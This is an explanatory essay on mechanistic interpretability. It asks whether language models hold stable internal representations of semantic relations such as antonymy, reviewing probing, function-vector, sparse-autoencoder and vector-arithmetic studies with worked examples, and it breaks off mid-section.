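# Whether Language Models Encode Stable Internal Representations of Semantic Relations

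## What does it mean for a language model to represent a relation?

A semantic relation is a link in meaning between words. *Hot* and *cold* are antonyms, or opposites, and *big* and *large* are synonyms. *Animal* is a hypernym of *dog*, a more general term, and *beagle* is a hyponym of *dog*, a more specific one. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can usually supply the opposite of a common word. The question is whether some state inside the model stands for "opposite of", and whether that state stays the same when the prompt's wording, question type or language changes. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

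Most of the experiments include antonymy, which covers several kinds of opposites. *Hot* and *cold* lie on a scale with *lukewarm* in between, *dead* and *alive* do not, and *teacher* and *pupil* are opposites only within one particular relationship. Datasets include even looser pairs. The sample prompts in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), pair *posterior* with *anterior*, but they also pair *classify* with *disorganize* and offer *hour* as the only plausible opposite of *minute*.

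Many studies also mix relations of meaning with facts and grammar. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents its main results on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, the capital cities of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Only the antonym task concerns a semantic relation in the strict sense. The seven "concepts" of Opiełka and colleagues include antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit) and causes (rain → wet), alongside translation, past tenses and plurals. Forming a plural is mostly a matter of spelling, and naming a capital takes a memorised fact, so a good average over such a mixture can hide a poor result on antonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) uses only relations of meaning, with 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet,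 a large lexical database of English, and 1,000 unrelated pairs for comparison.

### Tokens, layers and heads

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token position. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and from which every layer takes its input. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

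Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, extracts a vector from each, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of it to the current position. In the prompt "hot → cold, big →", the model makes its prediction at the final arrow. The arrow's initial vector contains nothing about *hot*, *cold* or *big*, so any information the model uses from those words there has to arrive through attention heads. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that transforms the information already at each position separately.

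Todd and colleagues write the whole process, for the last token of the prompt, as one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th of its $J$ attention heads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the usual arrangement, in which the heads first add their outputs to the residual stream and the MLP then works on the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

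Each of these vectors, whether the running total or a single term of the sum, is called an activation. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can delete one head's contribution, replace it with the same head's contribution on another prompt, or add a new vector, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. There are many heads to search through. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

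### One task in three formats

Researchers often specify a relation by example. An in-context prompt shows a few solved pairs and then a new input, and the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. A zero-shot prompt contains only the new input. The table shows the antonym task in three formats, using short illustrative prompts from Opiełka and colleagues.

| Format | Solved example | New input | Correct next token |
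|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | happy → sad | big → | small |
| Open-ended, French | heureux → triste | grande → | petite |
| Multiple-choice, English | happy → (a) funny (b) sad; answer: (b) | big → (a) small (b) smart; answer: ( | a |

In the experiments, open-ended prompts have five solved examples, and multiple-choice prompts have three, with four options each. Every row has the same relation but a different correct next token. A component that only made *small* more likely would help in the first row but not in the other two.

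To find out whether the model's internal state is also the same in every row, researchers need a way to compare vectors, and the usual one is cosine similarity. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ both have length 5, and their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling $v$ to $(8, 6)$ leaves the similarity at 0.96, since only direction counts. The similarity of $u$ and $(-4, 3)$ is 0 because the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and that of $u$ and $(-3, -4)$ is −1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so two activations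 with a similarity near zero are about as unlike as unrelated vectors.

A model that learns from contexts gives antonyms similar vectors rather than opposite ones, because antonyms occur in much the same contexts. *Happy* and *sad*, for example, both appear next to words like *person*, *feeling* and *day*. Diera and Scherp measured the cosine similarity of word pairs in GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs were almost equally similar in the middle layers. Measuring the similarity of *hot* to *cold* is therefore a poor way to test whether the model encodes their opposition. It is more useful to compare the activation from one antonym prompt with the activation from another antonym prompt, or from a synonym prompt.

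### Recognising a relation and applying it

Studies of antonymy test two abilities, often without distinguishing them. Recognising the relation means identifying *hot* and *cold*, when given both, as opposites rather than synonyms or unrelated words. Applying it means producing *cold* when given only *hot*, in a prompt that makes clear an opposite is wanted.

Diera and Scherp study recognition. They put both words into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and train a classifier to name the relation from the resulting activations, so the language model itself never answers a question. Todd and colleagues study application. They give the model one word, and it has to generate the other.

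Being able to recognise that two words are related does not guarantee being able to produce one from the other, or vice versa. People can often confirm that two rare words are opposites without being able to come up with either, and the same may be true of models. A model could also continue *hot* with *cold* because the words so often appear together, as *salt* and *pepper* do, without any internal state that marks them as opposites. Diera and Scherp cite earlier work in which good scores on relation benchmarks often came from memorised word pairs.

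Multiple-choice prompts combine the two abilities. The opposite is already among the options, so the model can compare them with the question word instead of generating the answer. It may not even need to identify the relation being tested. Opiełka and colleagues use random answers from other items as the wrong options, so the choices for *unveil* are *optional*, *mild*, *con* and *conceal*. A model that picked the word most closely related to *unveil*, by any relation, would answer correctly. A difference between a model's internal states on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts could therefore reflect a difference in the task as well as the format.

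### Three claims behind one phrase

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to give three criteria for a model's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. These criteria are more demanding than the common usage in machine learning, where "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. By that usage, any model that processes an antonym represents antonymy, so there would be nothing to investigate. Harding includes the third criterion because representations should help explain errors. For example, if a model answers *large* when the examples in its prompt call for the opposite of *big*,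 and its activations are those that normally accompany synonym prompts, the activations explain the mistake.

Relations can meet these criteria, just as simpler properties can. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that compares inputs. One part of the network represents whether two items are the same. When that part registers "same" for two items that differ, the error helps explain why the network's output is wrong.

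A state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and that the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

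With this in mind, the statement "the model encodes antonymy" can make at least three claims.

Representing a relation can mean that the relation is *decodable*, meaning that a simple classifier, trained on activations from some word pairs, correctly labels the relation between pairs it has not seen. The classifier should be simple because whether two words are opposites depends only on the words and their senses. Any activation that preserves these already contains the answer in some form, and a powerful enough classifier could compute it without the model having done so. Researchers catalogued many decodable properties between 2016 and 2019, but Barez and colleagues warn that the field still has to consider carefully what can be concluded from the presence of information.

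Representing a relation can mean having an activation that causally affects the model's output. For antonymy, inserting the activation makes the model more likely to produce a word's opposite, or removing it makes the model less likely to. Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's layer-12 activation at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added the average while the model processed a new word given without examples. GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Without the added vector, its average accuracy on prompts with no examples was 5.5% across six tasks.

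Saying that a model represents a relation can also mean that the representation is *format-invariant*, so that prompts for the same relation produce nearly the same activation whether they are in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice. Neither Harding's criteria nor Yetman's conditions require this. Yetman asks for robust behaviour, but a model could behave robustly by using a separate internal state for each format, as long as each state leads to the right answer.

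A made-up model shows that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. It handles two relations in two formats and has three heads, each of which outputs two numbers.

| | Antonym, open-ended | Synonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple-choice | Synonym, multiple-choice | Effect of deleting the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | none |
| Head B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | the model stops following the examples |
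| Head C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | none |

A classifier trained on Head A's output for open-ended prompts identifies the relation perfectly, but no later layer uses that output. The same classifier would get every multiple-choice prompt wrong because the head's code for the relation is reversed for those prompts.

Head B meets only the causal criterion. Deleting it eliminates the model's antonym answers, and restoring it brings them back. While it is active, later layers continue whatever pattern the examples show, but they get the pattern itself from elsewhere. Its output is the same for antonyms and synonyms, so no classifier could identify the relation from it. Its outputs in the two formats also have a cosine similarity of 0.

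Head C is perfectly invariant but uninformative, because it produces the same output for every input. A test of invariance therefore has to check that activations for the same relation are more alike than activations for different relations.

If a head output (1, 0) for antonyms and (0, 1) for synonyms in both formats, the relation would be decodable from its output and the representation would be format-invariant. It would also be causal only if later layers used it, which the head's outputs alone could not show. In real models, Opiełka and colleagues found similar heads, which group prompts by relation across formats, and called their summed outputs concept vectors. Almost none of these heads are among those with the largest causal effects, whose summed outputs Todd and colleagues call function vectors.

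## Can the relation between two words be read from a model's activations?

A classifier that reads antonymy from activations has to tell opposites from synonyms, which is hard to do from the contexts in which words occur. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) measured how similar the contexts of paired words are. On average, opposites had more similar contexts than synonyms or random pairs did. The scores varied so widely within each group that one pair's score was not enough to tell whether its words were opposites or synonyms.

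In *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) compared antonymy with three other relations and found that antonyms stand out by occurring together strongly, in a preferred order and within short spans, as in *rich and poor*. A model that learns to predict the next word could also use this pattern to learn which words are opposites. The same pattern makes experimental results harder to interpret, because a classifier could do well on antonyms just by detecting that two words often appear together.

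### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. They run the model on many word pairs, record an activation $x$ for each pair, and label it with the pair's relation. For each relation $r$, a linear probe learns a weight vector $w_r$ and a number $b_r$, the bias, and computes a score:

$$s_r = w_r \cdot x + b_r$$

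The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. Suppose activations have two entries, the antonym weights are (1, 0) with a bias of 0, and the synonym weights are (0, 1) with a bias of 0.5. The activation (2, 1) then has an antonym score of 2 and a synonym score of 1.5, so the probe labels the pair as antonyms. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on word pairs they left out of training.

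A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set in which (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) are all labelled as hypernymy. A classifier may learn only that *animal* is a typical hypernym, and then label any pair containing it as hypernymy. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) had already pointed out this "lexical memorization" in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*

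Linear probes are especially prone to it when they receive two word vectors side by side, each computed without the other word. The score is then the sum of a term for the first word, a term for the second word and the bias, which means that

$$s(\text{hot, cold}) + s(\text{big, small}) = s(\text{hot, small}) + s(\text{big, cold})$$

If the model processes two words separately, a linear probe on their activations can learn which words tend to have opposites, but not which words are each other's opposites. If it scores two antonym pairs above zero, it must also score above zero at least one of the mismatched pairs made by swapping their second words. If the model processes both words in one sentence, its layers may already have compared them. A linear probe cannot make that comparison itself, so if it recognises new antonym pairs, and no simpler cue identifies them, the model must have made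 the comparison.

To prevent memorisation, researchers can use different words for training and testing. If *body* and *leg* are in the training set, no test pair may contain either word or its plural. This can greatly reduce accuracy. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues probed BERT, an early transformer, for hypernymy. Accuracy was above 0.90 when the training set included one word of each test pair, but below 0.60, close to chance, when it included neither.

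Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could only do by learning them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Barez and colleagues point out that when selectivity is that low, it is impossible to tell whether the probe relies on the structure of interest or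 on something incidental.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method was selective. An activation that identifies a word also determines the word's random label, so a high control score may reflect the activations as well as the probe.

A control task also detects only one shortcut. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the control probe can beat chance only on test words that also occur in training. If the two sets share no words, the probe can only guess, and the comparison adds nothing. Other shortcuts require different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have exploited an activation's position in a chain of reasoning steps, so one control shuffled the real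 labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still did clearly better. An equivalent control for antonymy would shuffle the relation labels among word pairs that occur together equally often.

### Four relations in three models

Diera and Scherp probed Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They used 80% of their 5,000 WordNet pairs for training and 20% for testing, with no word in both sets. They put each pair in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". At every layer, they averaged the activations of all the tokens in the sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the pair as one of the four relations or "unrelated". Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

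The table shows the share of each relation's test examples that the probe labelled correctly. The first number in each cell is the average over all layers, and the second is the result at the best layer.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
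| Synonymy | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Antonymy is the easiest relation to decode in all three models, even though similarity of context is a poor guide to it. Synonymy is clearly the hardest only in the two smaller models, although Diera and Scherp describe it as the hardest in all three. In Llama, hypernymy has a lower average than synonymy, and the two are practically tied at their best layers.

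Because the training and test words don't overlap, the probe can't have relied on memorised words, but it could have used other cues. Antonyms often occur together, so when a model processes *rich* and then *poor*, its activations may reflect how expected the second word was, and a probe could use that. Many antonyms in WordNet also share a stem, as *able* and *unable* do, so a probe could learn to associate negative prefixes with antonymy without seeing the same word twice. Diera and Scherp report no control for either cue, and some of the 0.98 may come from them.

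They also tried to locate the signal within the model. For each relation, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the probe's accuracy at that layer, and rescaled the result so that 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last. The result was close to 0.5 in every case, and they conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers. However, a probe that worked equally well at every layer would produce exactly 0.5. Accuracy at the best layer is usually only a few points above the average across layers, and the position of the best layer is very uncertain. The data fit a signal spread through the whole model at least as well as one concentrated in the middle.

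Within each layer, the residual stream generally gave better results than the output of the attention heads or the MLP alone. MLP outputs were slightly more informative than attention outputs in Llama and about as informative in the smaller models. The sentences contain no solved examples, so these results provide little evidence about the heads that matter for in-context prompts.

Cosine similarity did much worse than the probes at separating synonyms from antonyms. It barely distinguished them in the middle layers and did slightly better in Pythia's initial word vectors and Llama's final layer. Probes can do better because they can give weight to small entries in a vector, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest ones. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe can tell them apart by the sign of the second entry. The comparison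 is not quite fair because Diera and Scherp measured similarity without the neutral sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

### Hypernyms and word order

Swapping the words in a hypernym pair turns it into a hyponym pair. Diera and Scherp used this to test whether a probe can detect the direction of the relation. The correct label for "The word animal relates to dog" is hypernymy, and the correct label for the reversed sentence is hyponymy. Unrelated pairs have the same label in either order.

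With Llama's activations, reversing the word order lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponym pairs, while accuracy for unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. The smaller models had the same pattern, with losses of 8 to 9 points for hypernym pairs and 24 to 29 points for hyponym pairs. A probe that ignored word order would have kept its original labels and been wrong about nearly all the reversed hypernym and hyponym pairs, so the activations contain information about the relation's direction.

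Diera and Scherp conclude that the models' representation of the hierarchy is biased towards hypernymy. The labels may explain part of the difference, because the right answer for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernymy", and the probes also had more trouble with that label in the main experiment.

### Words from separate sentences

Cao and colleagues studied the same Llama model and obtained much lower scores. They took nouns from a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each word's sense, and they used only pairs whose two words came from different sentences. They excluded words from the same sentence because occurring together could give the relation away. The model therefore never had both words in front of it, and any comparison had to happen in the probe:

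$$s_r = x^{\top} W_r \, y$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the final-layer activations of the two words, and $W_r$ is the matrix the probe learns for relation $r$. The score depends on how the two words combine, so the probe can in principle detect that *day* is paired with *night*. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the score on the real activations.

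They report F1, which combines the share of a relation's pairs that the probe finds with the share of the pairs it labels positive that are correct. A perfect score is 1. After the subtraction, Llama's F1 was 0.25 for hypernymy, 0.15 for antonymy and 0.10 for synonymy. The older method fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored about the same as Llama on antonymy, at 0.16.

The task was harder because the data contained only 137 pairs of antonymous senses alongside 500,000 unrelated pairs, and because F1 penalises false alarms, which the accuracy for a single relation does not. But the model also did not process the two words together, which is an important difference from Diera and Scherp's experiment. The low scores suggest that the position of *hot* in the model's vector space is not enough to identify *cold* as its opposite, at least with a probe of this kind. When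 both words are in the same sentence, the model may work out the relation, or its activations may only reflect that the words often occur together. Diera and Scherp's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Adding and removing sparse features

The individual entries of an activation are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

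$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{32{,}768} f_i \, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. The vector $b$ is the same for every input. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. They hope that each feature will correspond to a single recognisable property, but the training does not guarantee this.

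Diera and Scherp used existing autoencoders with dictionaries of 32,768 features. They trained probes on the feature strengths. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest probe weights, 256 for Llama and 296 for each of the smaller models, which is less than 1% of the dictionary. They then ran two activation patching tests. In the first, they injected the selected features into the activations of unrelated word pairs. In the second, they set the strengths of those features to zero in pairs that had the relation.

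To measure the effect, they compared the score of the target relation $t$ with the highest score among the other three relations:

$$\text{margin} = s_t - \max_{c \neq t} s_c$$

This comparison excludes "unrelated". The margin is positive when the probe favours the target relation. Another measure was how often the verdict changed. The table gives the results for Llama. The first column shows the increase in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the target relation, and the second shows the share of related pairs that it labelled correctly before the removal but not after.

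| Relation | Increase after injection | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The injections had close to the largest possible effect, raising the shares by 0.72 on average. The probe has to assign every unrelated pair to one of the four relations, so if all four tests used the same layer, the shares averaged 0.25 before injection and could rise by at most 0.75 on average. The effects were much smaller in the other models. The largest increase after injection was 0.25 in Pythia and 0.09 in GPT-2, and the largest loss after removal was 0.21 in Pythia and 0.14 in GPT-2.

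Diera and Scherp infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, across many features, because the relation is easy to add but hard to remove. They think hyponymy relies on a more compact set of features. The losses of 0.35 and 0.41 are too close to support much of a contrast, but removal lowered the margin by 0.94 standardised units for hyponymy and by only 0.18 for hypernymy.

All of these numbers describe the probe's classifications. Diera and Scherp did not measure, or claim to measure, whether the interventions changed the words that the model would produce. Their method of selecting features also makes large effects on the classifications likely. A linear probe's score changes by the size of the change in a feature multiplied by that feature's weight, so altering the features with the largest weights will usually move the score a lot. Altering random features had less than a tenth of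 the effect, but random features mostly have small weights. The tests are more useful as a measure of concentration, because they show that a few hundred features are enough to control the probe's classifications in Llama but not in GPT-2.

Information that a probe can read may not affect the output, as with the made-up Head A. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified a prompt's task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of an example, but replacing that activation with one from another task never made the model switch tasks.

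### Sentences the probe was not trained on

If Llama represents a relation independently of wording, a probe trained on some sentences should also work on others. Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the two words alone. These are the results, averaged over relations.

| Input | Mean accuracy over layers | Peak accuracy | Increase after injection | Loss after removal |
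|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| "A occurs with B" | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Word pair alone | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Mean accuracy fell by 25 points with the new sentence and by 17 points with the bare word pair. Diera and Scherp nevertheless conclude that the relation signals are "mostly prompt-invariant". They attribute the loss to the probe's calibration, meaning that the activations still contain the information but the probe's scores are no longer on the right scale.

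The two-entry probe from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the new sentence adds (0, 1) to every activation. The antonym pair at (2, 1) moves to (2, 2), and its synonym score rises to 2.5, above its antonym score of 2, so the probe misclassifies it as a synonym pair. Antonyms and synonyms are still as far apart as before, and lowering the synonym bias by 1 would correct every such error. Alternatively, the new sentence could change which direction distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. Adjusting the biases would not help then, because the probe would need new weights.

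Some loss of calibration is likely. Diera and Scherp averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. The pair makes up two of the six words in "The word A relates to B", two of the four in "A occurs with B", and all of the bare version. The average would therefore change even if the activations of A and B stayed the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar failure in probes that detect harmful requests. Further training rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°, and the probes still ranked requests about as well as before, but a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another.

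Diera and Scherp's evidence for stability is that peak accuracy changed little, but peaks can be misleading here. A probe that labelled every pair as antonyms would get a perfect score on antonymy. If poor calibration pushed the probe towards antonymy at one layer and towards synonymy at another, both relations could have high peaks even though the probe couldn't tell them apart. This would affect the table if Diera and Scherp took each relation's peak separately, as they did in the main experiment. It could explain why the new sentence produced a higher peak but a much lower mean than the original ones.

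The intervention results are also ambiguous. Removing the features changed more of the probe's predictions on the new inputs than on the original sentences, which suggests that the features were still present and still affected the probe's output. It could also mean that the correct relation had been ahead by a smaller margin on the new inputs, so a smaller change was enough to alter the prediction.

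A study of a different property, the truth of statements, gives evidence that wording can change how a model encodes a property. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on models including the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. They presented each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the weight vectors of the two probes were almost orthogonal. A probe trained on plain statements also ranked true statements above false ones less reliably when the question was present, with sharp drops at some layers. The probe's bias term cannot explain this, because it adds the same number to every score and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

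However, Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. The large change came from asking the model to judge the statement. "A occurs with B" gives the model no new task, so it is more like a change in wording than a request for a judgement. This somewhat favours the calibration explanation.

A direct test, which Diera and Scherp do not report, would be to keep the probe's weights and refit only its biases on the new sentences. If mean accuracy returned to about 0.72, calibration would explain the loss. If accuracy recovered only after the weights were also refitted, the linear code would have shifted with the template.

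## Can one vector offset or one linear map turn a word into its opposite?

Diera and Scherp gave their probes both words of a pair, but a model that applies a relation has to produce one word from the other. The simplest way to do this would be to add the same vector to the first word's vector for every pair.

Mikolov and colleagues made this idea well known in 2013. Their program word2vec learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur near it. They found that taking the vector for *king*, subtracting *man* and adding *woman* gives a point close to *queen*. A version with two numbers shows how this could work. Let the first number stand for royalty and the second for gender, with *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, −1) and *king* at (5, 1):

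$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (5, 1) - (1, 1) + (1, -1) = (5, -1)$$

Subtracting *man* from *woman* gives the offset (0, −2). Adding this offset to any male term gives its female counterpart, so *king* becomes *queen*. Turning *queen* back into *king* takes the reverse offset, (0, 2). A single offset for "opposite of" would have to work in both directions.

### Why a constant offset fails

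Todd and colleagues give a short proof that this is impossible. Suppose that adding some vector $v$ turned every word into its antonym. Then

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

If adding the same offset $v$ turns *big* into *small* and *small* into *big*, then big + 2$v$ = big, so $v$ = 0. *Big* and *small* would then have the same vector, and the model could not distinguish them. The same proof applies to synonymy, which is also symmetric.

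A single offset fails on hypernymy for a different reason. If *dog* + $v$ and *cat* + $v$ both equal *animal*, then *dog* and *cat* must have the same vector. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) suspected a similar problem with American cities and their states, because many cities share a state. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets with human judgements of how similar two relations are. Offsets matched the judgements better for some relations than for others, and part of the mismatch came from the geometry of vector spaces rather than from poor word vectors.

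The proof about antonyms assumes, among other things, that the offset has to work in both directions. Mikolov and colleagues published a test set with a category that pairs adjectives with their negated forms, such as *acceptable* and *unacceptable*. If every pair runs from the plain form to the negated one, a constant "negation" offset could work for the whole category.

The proof also assumes that each word has a single vector, used as both input and output. If the input is a middle-layer activation and the output is a last-layer activation, *big* has two different vectors and the equations no longer contradict each other. Another assumption is that no processing follows the addition. A constant function vector can still trigger antonyms because later layers process it together with the word.

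The proof excludes only exact offsets, but word vectors never line up exactly, so in practice researchers add the offset and take the closest word as the answer. A similar argument covers this case as long as the input word is a possible answer. Let $d$ be the difference *cold* − *hot*. For *hot* + $v$ to be closer to *cold* than to *hot*, $v$ has to point at least partly in the direction of $d$, and getting from *cold* to *hot* requires $v$ to point at least partly in the opposite direction. No vector does both, so the offset can give the right answer for at most one of the two words in each pair.

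### How scoring can hide the failure

The standard method for solving "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $a^* - a + b$. Most studies of analogies do not allow the three input words as answers. Linzen tested the method without this rule, using word2vec vectors and 14 categories of analogies. The closest word was $b$ itself in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. The offset $a^* - a$ was usually too small to bring the result closer to another word than to $b$.

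Excluding the input words from the possible answers raised average accuracy to 60%, but it also allowed methods to succeed without an offset. Linzen's simplest baseline ignores $a$ and $a^*$ and returns the nearest neighbour of $b$, which amounts to adding a zero vector. It averaged about 24% over all categories and reached 70% on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time, because in these cases the plural was close to the singular.

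Antonyms are also close to each other, so the rule that excludes the input word from the possible answers weakens the argument against offsets. Under this rule, a zero offset turns *hot* into *cold* and *cold* into *hot* whenever each is the other's nearest neighbour. This would not be evidence that the offset captures opposition, since the same zero offset would have to work for synonyms. It would also be unreliable, because synonyms are about as close together as antonyms, so the nearest neighbour of *big* could as easily be *large* as *small*.

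### Analogies inside a transformer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2023 that transformers also do some tasks through word2vec-style vector addition. Todd and colleagues note that these additions work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether analogies hold among the activations of Llama 2 7B. An activation for *Athens* encodes the word's meaning along with other information, such as its spelling and grammatical role, that could interfere with the arithmetic. To filter this out, they used concept induction heads, attention heads that copy the meaning of an earlier word. Token induction heads instead copy the word's exact tokens.

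*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identified concept heads by their ability to copy concepts that span several tokens. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) illustrates the method with the word *cardinals*, which the model splits into *card* and *inals*. The researchers take a head's output from a text where the model is about to repeat *cardinals*, patch it into an unrelated text, and supply *card* as the next token. If the patch makes *inals* more likely to follow, the head probably carried the whole word.

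Each head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it copies. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of 80 concept heads to get a single matrix $L$, the "concept lens", and applied it to every activation before doing the arithmetic. For example, they checked whether the word closest to

$$L\,\text{Athens} - L\,\text{Greece} + L\,\text{China}$$

was *Beijing*. The lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when it answered a prompt with five solved examples. These are stronger results than the usual ones for word2vec, because the input words were possible answers and a zero offset would have failed every time.

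A lens made from token induction heads worked better for relations that depend on spelling, such as *code* and *coding*. Different parts of the same activation therefore support different analogies. The concept lens's matrix uses all 4,096 dimensions, so it does not isolate a strict subspace of meaning, but accuracy stayed about the same when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest.

They did not expect the lens to work for opposites, citing the cyclic argument. That argument applies to one of their two datasets, which contains pairs such as *wish* and *regret* that have no natural order. The other dataset contains the plain and negated adjectives from Mikolov and colleagues, for which a one-way offset could in principle work. Filtering does not help an offset that has to work both ways, because the proof still holds after multiplying every vector by $L$ and then implies that $L$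 gives *big* and *small* the same vector.

### How a linear map avoids the problem

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix. Unlike an offset, it can move different words in different directions. Suppose the first of two numbers stands for the topic, such as temperature, and the second for polarity, meaning which end of the scale the word is on. Let *hot* be (3, 1) and *cold* be (3, −1). This matrix keeps the topic and flips the polarity:

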